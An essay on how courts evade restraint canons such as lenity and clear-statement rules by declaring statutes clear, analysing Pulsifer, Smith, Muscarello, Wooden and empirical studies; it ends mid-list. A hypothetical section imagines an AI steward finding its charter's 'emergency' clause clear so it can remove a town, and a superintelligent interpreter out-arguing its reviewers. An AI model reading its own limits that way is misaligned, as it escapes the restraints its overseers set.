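# How interpreters avoid restraint rules by declaring a text clear

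## Rules of restraint that apply only when a text is unclear

Courts and others who apply a written rule must decide what its words mean in a particular dispute. Lawyers call the accepted aids the tools of construction: grammar, dictionaries, context, and the document's structure and purpose. A judge usually uses these tools to find the best reading, meaning the one with the most support, and adopts it even if another reading has nearly as much.

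Some legal rules direct the interpreter to take the more limited or less drastic reading whenever a text is unclear. The interpreter decides whether the text is unclear, and can therefore avoid such a restraint rule by declaring the text clear. Lawyers have argued for decades about how far judges do this. The argument now also applies to charters, which are written sets of rights, limits and powers that bind AI systems. A charter could contain a restraint rule, and the AI would then have to decide whether the charter's own words were clear.

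### Lenity, clear statements and contra proferentem

The best-known restraint rule is the rule of lenity, under which a court reads an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025), a briefing for members of the U.S. Congress, describes it as a tie-breaker for when an ambiguous statute has two plausible readings. Chief Justice John Marshall called the rule old in 1820, in *United States v. Wiltberger*.

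In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines. Congress had defined the term to cover cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had taken a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a trial court sentenced him to three years in prison. An airplane is self-propelled and does not run on rails, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes granted that "vehicle" could include something that flies. But he wrote that in everyday speech the word means something that moves on land, and the Court threw out the conviction. He reasoned that people deserve fair warning of what is criminal, in language "that the common world will understand". Holmes never used the word "lenity", and one could fairly say that he found the statute clear in McBoyle's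 favour rather than unclear. Since McBoyle goes free on either reading, it is hard to tell from results alone how much the rule of lenity matters.

Eskridge and Frickey (1992), in *Quasi-Constitutional Law*, give two reasons for lenity: fair warning and limiting the discretion of prosecutors. Harawa, in *Reviving lenity*, adds the separation of powers, since only the legislature may create crimes, and treats the rule as a way to decide who bears the risk of a badly written law. Without lenity the defendant bears that risk, whereas lenity shifts it to the government, which can ask Congress for a better statute.

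Clear-statement rules mostly protect the division of powers. A court that applies one presumes that a statute does not have a certain effect, such as stripping a state of its immunity from lawsuits, unless Congress has said so plainly. Such a rule can do more than break ties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clear Statement Rules, Textualism, and the Administrative State* (2023), it may require a judge to reject the reading the judge thinks best because Congress did not state it plainly enough. Eskridge and Frickey sort the rules by strength. Legislative history or a statute's evident purpose can rebut a mere presumption, but only the statute's wording can satisfy a clear-statement rule, and a "super-strong" clear-statement rule requires wording that addresses the point very specifically.

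The most prominent recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 statute allows a president who has declared a national emergency to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump relied on those two words to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Six of the nine justices held that the statute grants no power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress would not hand over so large a power in vague language, and that the President had to "point to clear congressional authorization". Only two colleagues joined that part of the opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary tools of construction were enough without a special rule. The case therefore illustrates a clear-statement rule well, but it is weaker evidence that the rule decided the outcome.

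Private contracts also have a restraint rule. Under *contra proferentem*, roughly "against the one who puts it forward", a court reads an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation* calls this the first principle of insurance law, where the drafter is almost always the insurer. In one New York case, the only vehicle a policy covered was a snowmobile, and the question was whether the term "motor vehicle" in an add-on for accidents with underinsured motorists included it. The appeals court found the policy ambiguous when read as a whole and ruled against the insurer, State Farm, as the New York Appellate Digest's *Ambiguity Should Have Been Resolved Against the Insurer* reports.

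### The clarity finding, and who makes it

Lenity, clear-statement rules and contra proferentem protect different people, but a court applies each of them in the same two steps. It first makes a clarity finding, which is a decision about whether the text is clear. It then applies the rule's default only if the text is unclear. Under lenity the defendant goes free, under a clear-statement rule the official lacks the power, and under contra proferentem the drafter loses. The clarity threshold is how well supported a reading must be before the text counts as clear, and it is higher for a clear-statement rule than for an ordinary tie-breaker.

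These rules therefore apply only if a judge first finds the text unclear, and judges can disagree completely about that. *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019) concerned whether an arbitration agreement let workers bring claims as a group. A lower court found the agreement ambiguous and, as the American Law Institute recounts, applied California's version of contra proferentem against the company that had drafted it. The Supreme Court reversed because, under federal arbitration law, an ambiguous agreement is not a sufficient basis for group proceedings. Several justices thought the agreement was unambiguous, but they read it in opposite ways. By SCOTUSblog's account, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that it unambiguously required individual arbitration, while Justice Elena Kagan's main dissent said it unambiguously allowed group arbitration. If a majority had shared either view, that finding would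 have settled the contract's meaning before any default rule applied.

In the New York case, State Farm had an interest in the policy being clear, but it did not decide whether it was. Prosecutors likewise do not decide whether the statutes they enforce are ambiguous. A rule of this kind is less reliable when the party it would restrain also decides whether the text is clear.

For forty years, American courts followed a rule of this kind, the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984. A judge reviewing a federal agency's action asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The doctrine required deference to the agency rather than a narrow reading, but it too restrained judges only when they found the text unclear. *New Grounds for Lenity* (2025) describes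 how courts increasingly found statutes unambiguous, which sharply limited the doctrine before the Supreme Court abandoned it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) abolished *Chevron* deference, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute only if the statute was ambiguous. Roberts wrote for the majority that the concept of ambiguity had "always evaded meaningful definition", so one judge might see it everywhere and another might never encounter it. The Court itself had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. An agency could also displace a court's earlier reading of a statute unless that court had called the statute "unambiguous", which gave judges who wanted their readings to last a reason to use the word. The majority was arguing for the doctrine's abolition, and the dissent cited a study in which *Chevron*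 made judges agree more often. The majority replied that judges who reach the deference step will naturally agree that the agency wins, and that this doesn't show they can easily identify ambiguity. That reply seems right, but it leaves open how often judges were wrong to find a statute clear.

Eskridge and Frickey observed something similar to *Chevron* in the canon that tells courts to avoid readings that would raise constitutional doubts. The Supreme Court invoked this canon often in the late 1970s but could always avoid it, because it did not apply to unambiguous text. Bryan Garner, a lexicographer who writes on legal language for the *ABA Journal*, finds that judges generally define ambiguity with care and make major interpretive moves depend on it, but are "remarkably reluctant" to say that a text is ambiguous. Even lenity restrains judges to some extent, because on Harawa's account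 its purpose is to stop them from extending criminal liability beyond what the legislature clearly prescribed.

A judge who finds a statute ambiguous and then refuses to defer openly breaks a restraint rule, but one who finds the statute clear can avoid the rule without defying it. The opinion then relies on dictionaries, context and structure, as ordinary opinions do, and looks the same whether the text really was clear or the judge merely preferred it to be. Manufactured clarity is a clarity finding that lets the interpreter escape a restraint rule even though the stated reasons do not rule out a competing reasonable reading. The charge needs proof in each case, because many texts are clear and a judge who gains by saying so may still be correct.

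### Ambiguity and vagueness

Under the courts' stock formula, which Garner quotes, a provision is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation. This conflates two things that linguists and philosophers distinguish. *Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (Solum 2010) discusses the difference between them before trying to define interpretation.

Strictly speaking, a word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings. In *United States v. Santos* (2008), the Supreme Court applied a money-laundering statute that punished certain uses of the "proceeds" of crime. "Proceeds" can mean all of an enterprise's receipts or only its profits. The Congressional Research Service explains that a plurality of the justices chose profits because that reading always favours the defendant.

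A word is vague when it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. For example, a reply within the hour is "prompt" and a reply after a year is not, but nobody can name the day when a reply stops being prompt. Garner calls ambiguity a disease in legal drafting but considers vagueness often useful because it gives a text breadth.

Context can cure ambiguity outright: a reader who learns that a contract concerns fishing rights knows which sort of "bank" it means. It does less for vagueness. Someone could know everything about a reply that took nine days and still not know whether to call it prompt. Yet lawyers say "ambiguous" for both, and a restraint rule written for "ambiguous" or "unclear" texts usually leaves open whether a borderline case is enough to set it off. (Criminal law muddies the vocabulary further with the void-for-vagueness doctrine, under which a court strikes down a statute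 that gives no fair notice of what it forbids. Lenity leaves the statute standing and reads it narrowly.)

### The town below the dam

Suppose a charter governs an AI steward responsible for a region's public safety. One clause provides that the steward "may not remove people from their homes except in an emergency". Another requires unclear clauses to be given their less drastic reading. An old dam stands above one of the region's towns, and the steward calculates that it will probably fail within ten years. The steward wants to move the town. Does the risk from the dam count as an "emergency"?

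A decent case can be made that the danger is an emergency. It is grave and more likely than not to arrive, and resettling a whole town takes years, so a steward that waits for the first cracks may act too late. Governments also use the word "emergency" for situations that last a very long time. Roberts noted in the tariff case that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 statute are still in force, including the first, which a president declared more than four decades ago over the Iranian hostage crisis.

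But most people would say that an emergency is sudden and calls for action now. Ten years leaves time to repair the dam, lower the reservoir, or ask the people who wrote the charter for permission. And if any probable disaster within a decade counts, the exception could apply so often that the rule rarely constrains anyone. Roberts cited those lingering emergencies as a warning, along with Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

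The word "emergency" is ambiguous, because it can mean either a sudden crisis or a grave danger that demands a response. It is also vague, because anyone would call a dam that will fail tonight an emergency, but no particular number of weeks or years until the failure marks the point where it stops being one.

The steward can make one of three findings. If "emergency" clearly does not cover the dam, the town stays. If the word is unclear, the less drastic reading applies and the town stays, though the steward may still warn people, strengthen the dam and offer new houses to anyone willing to go. The steward may move everyone only if "emergency" clearly does cover the dam, and it has a reason to want that finding. Its motive need not be bad, since people will drown if it follows the restraint rule and the dam breaks. The tariff case was similar in one respect: the President's own declaration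 of an emergency unlocked the power he wanted, and the government maintained that no court could review the declaration.

Justice Antonin Scalia asked "How clear is clear?" about *Chevron* in 1989, and thirty-five years later the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that it was "no closer to an answer". The steward may well move the town if it needs only to think its reading somewhat better than the alternative, but it may not if one surviving reasonable objection is enough to make the clause unclear. The charter lets the steward decide whether the clause is clear, though it could have given that decision to a court, a panel of residents or a second AI. The decision may also be hard to check. An appeals court can redo a trial judge's reading because its members have much the same training and abilities. A superintelligent interpreter, an AI that far exceeds the best human lawyers at finding, weighing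 and presenting arguments about a text, might give its reviewers four hundred pages on the word "emergency" in which they could find no mistake, and they would still have to decide whether the reading it had rejected was reasonable.

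## How a court finds a disputed statute clear

In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court majority granted that a statute had two grammatical readings but still concluded that it was clear. Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine and faced a mandatory minimum of fifteen years in prison. Under a "safety valve" in federal law, judges disregard such minimums when a defendant meets five conditions. Pulsifer's case depended on the condition about past crimes, section 3553(f)(1), which Congress had loosened in the First Step Act of 2018.

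This condition uses the points that the federal Sentencing Guidelines attach to past convictions: three for a prison sentence of more than thirteen months, two for a sentence between sixty days and thirteen months, and one for anything shorter. The judge must find that "the defendant does not have":

- (A) "more than 4 criminal history points", leaving out points from 1-point offences;
- (B) "a prior 3-point offense"; and
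- (C) "a prior 2-point violent offense".

Pulsifer had two earlier 3-point offences, which gave him six points. He had A and B but not C, because he had no 2-point violent offence. The question was whether he was someone who "does not have" A, B, and C.

Pulsifer read "and" as joining the three items, so that only a defendant with all three loses the safety valve. He did not have all three, so he argued that he qualified. The government read the same words as a checklist, under which a defendant with any one of the items loses the safety valve. The dissent cited U.S. Sentencing Commission estimates that about 33% of drug offenders had qualified under the old law, and that about 66% would qualify on Pulsifer's reading and about 44% on the government's.

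Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, held that grammar could not settle the matter. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only doing both, while a hospital that tells a patient not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before an operation forbids each of the three. People understand both instructions because they know something about driving and surgery, and Kagan concluded that a reader of section 3553(f)(1) likewise has to look at what A, B and C contain.

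### The surplusage argument and the dissent's answer

A defendant who has B and C has a 3-point offence and a 2-point offence. That makes five points, which is more than four, so the defendant always has A as well. On Pulsifer's reading, subparagraph A therefore never changes a result. Courts presume that every part of a statute has some effect, which lawyers call the canon against surplusage. Kagan thought this presumption especially strong here because the redundant part would be a whole subparagraph, the first of three, rather than a stray word that might have escaped notice. According to Mann, in *Supreme Court limits “safety valve” in federal sentencing law*, Kagan's acceptance of the government's view rests squarely on this point.

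She also argued that Pulsifer's reading would not sort defendants by the seriousness of their records. A defendant with five violent 3-point offences would be eligible for the safety valve because he had no 2-point offence, while a defendant with a much less serious record of one 3-point offence and one violent 2-point offence would not.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that a 3-point offence and a 2-point offence do not always add up to five points under the guidelines, because judges leave some convictions out of the total, including foreign and old ones. A defendant might have finished a three-year sentence twenty years ago and have a recent 2-point assault. Gorsuch would say that this person has a 3-point offence and a violent 2-point offence but only two countable points. Subparagraph A then has an effect, because without it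 this defendant would lose the safety valve.

Kagan answered that there is no such thing as a 3-point offence that adds no points, because the guidelines assign points only by adding them to a total, and their commentary gives an old conviction none. Gorsuch objected that she was adding words to B and C, since the statute refers to a "3-point offense" and not to an offence that scores three points. He also thought the sorting argument was weak because any checklist sorts defendants crudely. Even on the government's reading, one extra day in prison can turn a 2-point offence into a 3-point one and disqualify a defendant. A judge can still impose a long sentence on those who qualify.

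Pulsifer also had evidence about ordinary usage. Congress wrote "or" in three neighbouring conditions where one trait was enough to disqualify a defendant. A survey described in a brief to the Court found that the largest share of ordinary readers read a sentence with this structure as Pulsifer did. The government had conceded in the lower courts that his reading was the "most natural" one. It first argued that "and" meant "or", and turned to the checklist theory after losing on that argument. Three federal appeals courts had agreed with Pulsifer and four with the government.

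### From two readings to one

Pulsifer argued that the text was at least uncertain, so the rule of lenity should decide the case in his favor. Kagan replied that the two grammatical readings "reduce to one" in context, so lenity did not apply.

Her argument is strong, because grammar permits many readings that nobody would accept. She imagined a college that offers scholarships to athletes who did not "fail a course", "commit plagiarism" and "get arrested". Grammatically, a student who failed and plagiarised but was not arrested could claim the money, yet no one would call the policy unclear. If a second grammatical reading were enough for lenity, a defendant could win by ignoring everything in a statute except its syntax. The government's concession doesn't settle much either, since surplusage is a reason to depart from the most natural reading.

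The surplusage argument defeats Pulsifer's reading only if "3-point offense" means what Kagan took it to mean. Her account of the guidelines is probably the better one, but Chief Judge William Pryor of the Eleventh Circuit, a former acting chair of the Sentencing Commission, had read them the other way, as had Judge Diane Wood of the Seventh. It is hard to call their view unreasonable, and if it is reasonable, then subparagraph A has a function and Pulsifer's reading survives. Kagan made a good case that the government's reading was the best one, but a weaker case that it was the only plausible one. This gives some support to the charge that the Court manufactured clarity, though a reader who thinks the guidelines rule out Pryor's view should reject it.

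Gorsuch also found the statute clear, but he thought it favoured Pulsifer. He invoked the rule of lenity only for readers who still had a reasonable doubt. All nine justices found the text clear but split six to three on its meaning.

### Four ways past the rule of lenity

Two older cases concern another statute, which adds years in prison for anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug-trafficking crime. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the defendant had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), he had driven marijuana to a sale with a handgun locked in the glove compartment of his truck. The Supreme Court ruled against both men. Together with *Pulsifer*, these opinions contain four moves by which a court can find a statute clear, each of which is sometimes good reasoning.

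One way a court finds a disputed statute clear is to call the rival reading possible but not reasonable. In *Smith*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that trading a gun is employing it, and therefore using it. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether your grandfather's stick hangs in the hall. O'Connor answered that the "mere possibility of articulating a narrower construction" does not trigger lenity. That is surely right as a general statement, since a good lawyer can articulate a narrower construction of almost any text. But Scalia's construction was close to how most people talk, and he thought the question at least "eminently debatable".

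O'Connor's best evidence was a nearby section on forfeiture, where Congress described guns as "used" in crimes in which they were merchandise. That gives someone who held the narrower reading a reason to drop it. A dictionary entry broad enough to cover both readings shows only that the court's reading is possible. A court evades a restraint rule by declaring the text clear when its reasons show only that the rival reading is weaker, but it treats that reading as ruled out.

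A court can also consider lenity last. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1961 that the rule operates at the end of statutory interpretation. Solan, in *Law, Language, and Lenity* (1998), argues that Frankfurter invented a history to make this look traditional. Solan points out that courts that first consult legislative history and other outside material will find less uncertainty and so apply lenity less often. Romantz, in *Reconstructing the Rule of Lenity* (2018), describes what remains of the rule as a tiebreaker that the Court mentions after it has settled what Congress meant.

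Some version of this ordering is plainly correct, because a reader who has not finished the statute doesn't yet know whether it is ambiguous. But some interpretive tools favour one side. Legislators pass criminal statutes to punish something, so an appeal to purpose will usually resolve a doubt in the prosecution's favour. It would also favour the AI steward above the dam, because the purpose of a public-safety charter supports moving the town. If the interpreter consults purpose before asking whether the text is clear, there may be no doubt left for the restraint rule to resolve.

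Late tools also fit badly with lenity's aim of fair warning. Kagan wrote in her dissent in *Yates v. United States* (2015) that an ordinary citizen who wants to know what a statute covers will look at its plain text, and is less likely to consult "the superfluity principle". Kaiser (2015) quotes the passage with approval in *The Supreme Court, Fishing, and the Rule of Lenity*. In 2024 Kagan decided *Pulsifer* largely on superfluity. The two opinions are compatible, since the safety valve instructs judges at sentencing and few drug dealers plan their conduct around it. But to find the safety valve as clear as she did, a reader would need to consult the sentencing guidelines and work through the calculations.

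A third way to avoid the rule is to raise the level of ambiguity needed to trigger it. Harawa traces the now familiar demand for "grievous" ambiguity to *Huddleston v. United States* (1974), which concerned a man who had lied on a form while redeeming pawned rifles. The Court said it saw no "grievous ambiguity or uncertainty" in the statute, and offered little explanation of the phrase. The remark was harmless as a description of one statute, but the Court turned it into a requirement in *Chapman v. United States* (1991), which concerned whether the weight of a dose of LSD includes the blotter paper that holds it. *New Grounds for Lenity* recounts that the Court held there that lenity does not apply "unless" the ambiguity is grievous.

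*Muscarello* contains the best defence of a raised threshold for ambiguity. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that "most statutes are ambiguous to some degree", so defendants would win automatically in a great many cases if any ambiguity sufficed. He had searched newspapers for sentences about carrying weapons and vehicles, and found that perhaps a third or more referred to carrying a gun in a car. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting for four justices, asked what the other two-thirds meant. Muscarello would probably have won on that evidence under a modest threshold, but requiring "grievous" ambiguity allowed the Court to concede some ambiguity and still rule against him.

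Some threshold is unavoidable, then. The objection to this one is that nobody has defined it. The Eighth Circuit demanded grievous ambiguity when it ruled against Pulsifer, and three advocacy groups attacked the standard in FAMM, ACLU, and NACDL's *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, where they call "grievous ambiguity" a term that is "itself deeply ambiguous". The Supreme Court affirmed but wrote "genuinely ambiguous" instead, without choosing between the standards. Harawa reports that every federal appeals court has at some time used the grievous standard and at some time the easier one of reasonable doubt. A judge with two precedents to pick from can settle on the threshold after seeing which result each would produce. (Justices Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh argued over the right standard in 2022, without a majority for either.)

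The fourth way is to discount disagreement among judges. The three groups counted more than two dozen appeals judges who had disagreed about section 3553(f)(1), and argued that if lenity does not apply to such a text, it never will. Kagan's opinion mentions the split among the appeals courts as the reason for taking the case but gives it no weight in deciding whether the text is ambiguous. The Court took the same approach in *Moskal v. United States* (1990), where a defendant asked for lenity partly because some courts had already read the statute his way.

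Courts have good reason to discount disagreement among judges. Judges make mistakes, and half of them may have overlooked an argument that the other half noticed. The Supreme Court also takes many of its cases because lower courts disagree, so if every split proved ambiguity, lenity would decide a large part of its criminal docket. Discounting becomes suspect when a court never explains how so many trained readers came to hold a view that it calls implausible. Kagan did try to explain this, arguing at length that the dissent had misread the guidelines as a two-step calculation. Such an explanation at least shows critics where the court thinks the error lies.

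### When plain words become unclear

Judges also do the opposite and find plain-looking words unclear. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged her under a statute implementing an international chemical weapons treaty. The statute defines a chemical weapon as almost any toxic chemical not intended for a peaceful purpose. Chief Justice John Roberts nevertheless found it ambiguous, in part because of "the deeply serious consequences of adopting such a boundless reading". He then required a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes, and found none. Scalia agreed that the conviction should be overturned, but on constitutional grounds. He thought the statute plainly covered what she had done, and he ridiculed the idea that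 serious consequences make a text ambiguous.

Doerfler (2018), in *High-Stakes Interpretation*, finds that courts tend to call language "less than clear" when much depends on it, even if the same language would pass as "unambiguous" in an ordinary case. He reasons that calling a text clear means claiming to know what it means, and that people demand more evidence for knowledge when a mistake would be more serious. This explanation is more generous than the cynical one, that judges follow the text until they care about the result. If Jane has checked the timetable, she can fairly say she knows her train will arrive at seven when she is in no hurry, but the same check no longer seems enough when she cannot be late. A judge who is about to strike down an act of Congress may likewise need to be surer of its meaning than a judge in a routine case.

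This argument persuasively explains why a judge should reread a statute when the stakes are high, but it doesn't show that the judge will find another plausible reading. In *Bond* there was evidence for one, since hardly anyone would call a poisoned doorknob a chemical weapon and the ordinary sense of a term can affect how its definition is read. The high stakes gave Roberts a reason to take that evidence seriously. If the consequences had been his only evidence, he would have had no answer to Scalia's complaint, because the bad consequences of one reading don't by themselves make another reading possible.

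Doerfler's argument can also support lenity. A wrong answer against defendants in *Pulsifer* could keep thousands of people in prison for additional years. After a wrong answer in their favor, a judge would still set each sentence and could still make it long. Because the first error would do much more harm, a court following Doerfler would want to be very sure before it called the text clear against the defendant.

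*Yates* is a more doubtful example of the pattern. A fishing captain had undersized red grouper thrown overboard, and prosecutors charged him under a law passed after a wave of financial scandals, which forbids destroying any "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A fish is tangible, but five justices ruled for the captain. Four of them reasoned that, alongside "record" and "document", "tangible object" means something people use to record or preserve information. Doerfler reports that another scholar, Richard Re, treats *Yates* as a low-stakes case in which purpose overcame plain text. Doerfler disputes that the text was plain to begin with, which seems right. The words look plain in isolation, but much less so after "record" and "document", which suggest a second reading. In *Pulsifer*, context instead eliminated one of two apparent readings.

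### How often lenity decides a case

The most careful recent count, *Ad Hoc Constructions of Penal Statutes* (Johnson 2024), covers all forty-three cases from the 2013 to 2022 terms in which the Supreme Court interpreted a penal statute, a category that includes some deportation laws. Johnson read the opinions, the briefs and about 3,300 pages of oral argument. The Court chose the narrower of the readings before it in twenty-seven cases and the broader in sixteen. Lawyers or justices had raised lenity in twenty-one of the twenty-seven. The Court's main opinion mentioned it in three and firmly relied on it in none.

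Defendants therefore won most of these cases without lenity, usually because the Court found that the ordinary meaning of the text favoured them. These wins complicate the charge that judges declare statutes clear to escape the rule, since lenity would have favoured the defendant too. Any evasion would show in the sixteen cases that defendants lost, but Johnson's detailed tally of interpretive rules leaves those cases out.

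Earlier counts differ, partly because they measure different things. Blackman (2009), in *Rule of Lenity on the Roberts Court similar to Usage on Roberts Court*, repeats a textbook's finding that the Court cited lenity in just over a quarter of its criminal-statute cases between 1984 and 2006. Intisar Rabb, in a study Johnson discusses, found that the Court applied the rule in about a third of cases between 2005 and 2017, but Rabb included opinions that used lenity as "window dressing" for a conclusion reached on other grounds. An undated Federalist Society paper looked for cases in which lenity had broken a tie and found one since the 2006–07 term, the money-laundering decision in *Santos*. A Harvard Law Review comment, *United States v. Santos* (2008), described that decision as the start of a revival, but Johnson's figures show little sign of one.

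A 2006 Harvard note, which *New Grounds for Lenity* cites, comes closest to directly counting findings of clarity. It examined forty-eight lenity cases from William Rehnquist's years as chief justice and concluded that the Court had found the statute unambiguous in thirty. Some of those findings are inferences, because the note counted a statute as implicitly unambiguous when the Court had ruled for the government without mentioning lenity.

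Other patterns in the data are suggestive at best. Corriston (2024) reports a suspicion that courts apply lenity more readily to white-collar defendants than to blue-collar ones. In Johnson's set, the Court read eight of twelve white-collar statutes narrowly, compared with nine of sixteen firearms statutes and all three drug statutes. Lawyer quality may matter more. Defendants who wanted a narrow reading won it in twenty-one of thirty cases with specialist Supreme Court counsel and in five of twelve cases without. Johnson makes no causal claim from so few cases.

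Johnson also compared lenity with four other rules that favour narrow readings, and the figures are direct evidence on whether a trigger weakens a restraint rule. Under constitutional avoidance, courts avoid readings that would raise constitutional doubts. Under vagueness avoidance, they avoid readings that would leave a crime too indefinite. Under the federalism presumption, they assume that Congress does not take over ordinary state matters unless it says so clearly. Under the mental-state presumption, they assume that a crime requires a guilty mind even if the statute does not mention one. The table covers the twenty-seven narrow decisions.

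| Rule | Cases in which lawyers or justices raised it | Cases in which the Court mentioned it | Cases in which the Court relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenity | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Constitutional avoidance | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Vagueness avoidance | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Federalism presumption | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Mental-state presumption | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Lenity and constitutional avoidance apply only after a court has found ambiguity, and the Court relied on one of them once in thirty-four opportunities. The federalism and mental-state presumptions apply from the start, and the Court relied on them six times in fourteen. Johnson thinks the ambiguity requirement explains much of the gap. It may, but the numbers are tiny. Lawyers also raise lenity in nearly every criminal case, including many where it has little chance, which would lower its success rate even if the requirement made no difference.

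## The view that courts should seek the best reading and drop clarity thresholds

Some judges think courts should stop asking whether a statute is clear and simply apply the best reading, even if it is only slightly better than the alternatives. Brett Kavanaugh, then a federal appeals judge in Washington, made this case in "Fixing Statutory Interpretation", a book review he published in 2016, two years before he joined the Supreme Court. Blackman (2016), in *Kavanaugh*, quotes his main complaint, that judges often cannot decide whether a text is clear "in a settled, principled, or evenhanded way".

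### Sixty-forty or ninety-ten

Kavanaugh thought judges lacked both a threshold for clarity and a way to apply one. No precedent settles whether a statute is clear when a judge favours one reading by 60–40. Even if every judge on a court agreed to require 80–20, they would still be unable to measure whether a particular sentence met that standard. In a passage quoted in Notice & Comment's *Kavanaugh, Eskridge, Baude & Sachs on Legal Interpretation*, Kavanaugh guessed that he called a statute clear at about 65–35. A few of his colleagues seemed to want 90–10, at least in some cases, and others were content with 55–45.

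Nobody calculates these numbers, but they help explain how two judges can agree on what a statute most likely means and still decide the case differently. In a published lecture, *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, Kavanaugh (2018) gives the example of the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on the Affordable Care Act, which required most Americans to buy health insurance or make a payment. By his account, Chief Justice John Roberts and the four dissenters agreed that the best reading made the payment a penalty and that, on that reading, Congress had no power to impose the requirement. They disagreed only about whether the text was ambiguous enough to apply the canon of constitutional avoidance. Roberts thought it was, so he could treat the payment as a tax, and the requirement survived.

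Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit has written that "There is no metric for clarity", and *How Clear is “Clear”?* ranks him as even more sceptical than Kavanaugh. Doerfler answers both by arguing that a text can be clear enough for a particular purpose. Scalia asked "How clear is clear?" in a 1989 article that supported *Chevron* deference. But he called the ambiguity test the "chink in Chevron's armor" and predicted that judges' future disagreements over agency readings would be about whether the statute was ambiguous.

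Kavanaugh also worried about bias. The parties argue every issue in the same set of briefs, so a judge who is deciding whether a statute is ambiguous already knows who will win if it is. In Kavanaugh's experience, most judges apply these doctrines as faithfully as they can, but their policy preferences can unconsciously influence whether they find a statute ambiguous. If he is right, a judge can wrongly declare a statute clear while sincerely believing that it is.

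He proposed that courts first find the best reading from the words, the rest of the statute and the ordinary rules of English usage. They could then depart from that reading, "openly and honestly", if a settled rule required it, such as the presumption that a statute does not apply abroad or that a crime requires a guilty mind. He would consider dropping constitutional avoidance, and a finding of ambiguity would no longer allow courts to use legislative history or defer to an agency's reading of a specific term. He does not list lenity among the rules he would keep or those he would change.

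The proposal is attractive because it is easier to judge which of two readings is better than to judge how much better it is, just as most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing by how many kilos. But when two readings are close, judges will also disagree about which is better. Dropping the clarity threshold would not have settled any dispute in *Pulsifer*, where every justice found the statute clear. It would help most in cases like the one on health insurance, where the judges agree on the best reading but disagree about how much better it is.

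### A judge who never found an ambiguity

Judge Raymond Kethledge of the Sixth Circuit thinks judges can nearly always find the best reading of a statute. In *Ambiguities and Agency Cases*, Kethledge (2017) reports that in almost ten years as a judge he had never found a statute ambiguous in his own opinions. He compares ambiguities to manufacturing defects in a modern car, which happen but are rare given the number of parts. In his view, a complicated statute only means more work for the judge, and with enough work the other readings "are eventually revealed as imposters".

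His simplest example is the case of Phillip Zabawa, who started a fight with an officer in the federal courthouse in Detroit. The officer headbutted Zabawa and ended up with a cut over his own eye, but could not say whether the headbutt or one of Zabawa's punches had caused it. Zabawa faced up to twenty years if he had "inflicted" the injury. The government argued that to inflict is to cause, and that Zabawa had caused every injury in a fight he started. One dictionary definition supported that reading, and another, "to give by or as if by striking", supported Zabawa.

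Kethledge and his colleagues looked at how people ordinarily use the word "inflict". Othello inflicts the wound that kills him, although Iago brought him to it. The Germans inflicted the losses at Arnhem, although Field Marshal Montgomery sent his paratroopers there. The court concluded that to inflict means to cause harm directly by physical force, and it reversed the conviction for the more serious offence.

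This is good interpretive work, and it shows why two dictionary definitions should not be enough to make a statute ambiguous. It is less certain that the government's reading was an imposter. People also say that Montgomery inflicted heavy losses on the Germans, though his soldiers did the shooting, so "inflict" does not always require the direct physical contact the court had in mind. The government's reading was weaker, but a trial judge had adopted it. Zabawa would have won under lenity too, so the case does not show what happens to a defendant whose reading is slightly weaker than the government's.

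Kethledge's ten years without finding an ambiguity could mean that statutes rarely have two reasonable readings, or that a judge who has worked hard to choose one reading no longer sees much merit in the other. To tell which, someone would have to show the rejected readings to people who had not yet chosen a reading themselves.

### From "best" to "clear" in *Wooden*

Kavanaugh applied these ideas to lenity in the Supreme Court's *Wooden v. United States* (2022). In 1997, William Wooden and three others had broken into a storage facility in Georgia and stolen from ten of its units. In 2014 he let a police officer into his home, and the officer saw guns, which Wooden could not lawfully have because he was a convicted felon. The probation office at first recommended 21 to 27 months in prison. But federal law sets a minimum of fifteen years for someone with three earlier violent felonies "committed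 on occasions different from one another", and the trial judge counted each storage unit as a separate occasion and sentenced him to 188 months.

All nine justices ruled for Wooden. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an ordinary person would describe the burglaries as happening on one occasion, just as a wedding is one occasion although the ceremony, the dinner and the dancing follow one another. Justice Neil Gorsuch would have relied on lenity, since every judge who heard the case before it reached the Court had ruled the other way. Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion and wrote separately to explain why lenity should play almost no part in such cases. His argument runs as follows:

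1. A court may apply lenity only if a statute is still "grievously ambiguous" after the court has used every tool of construction.
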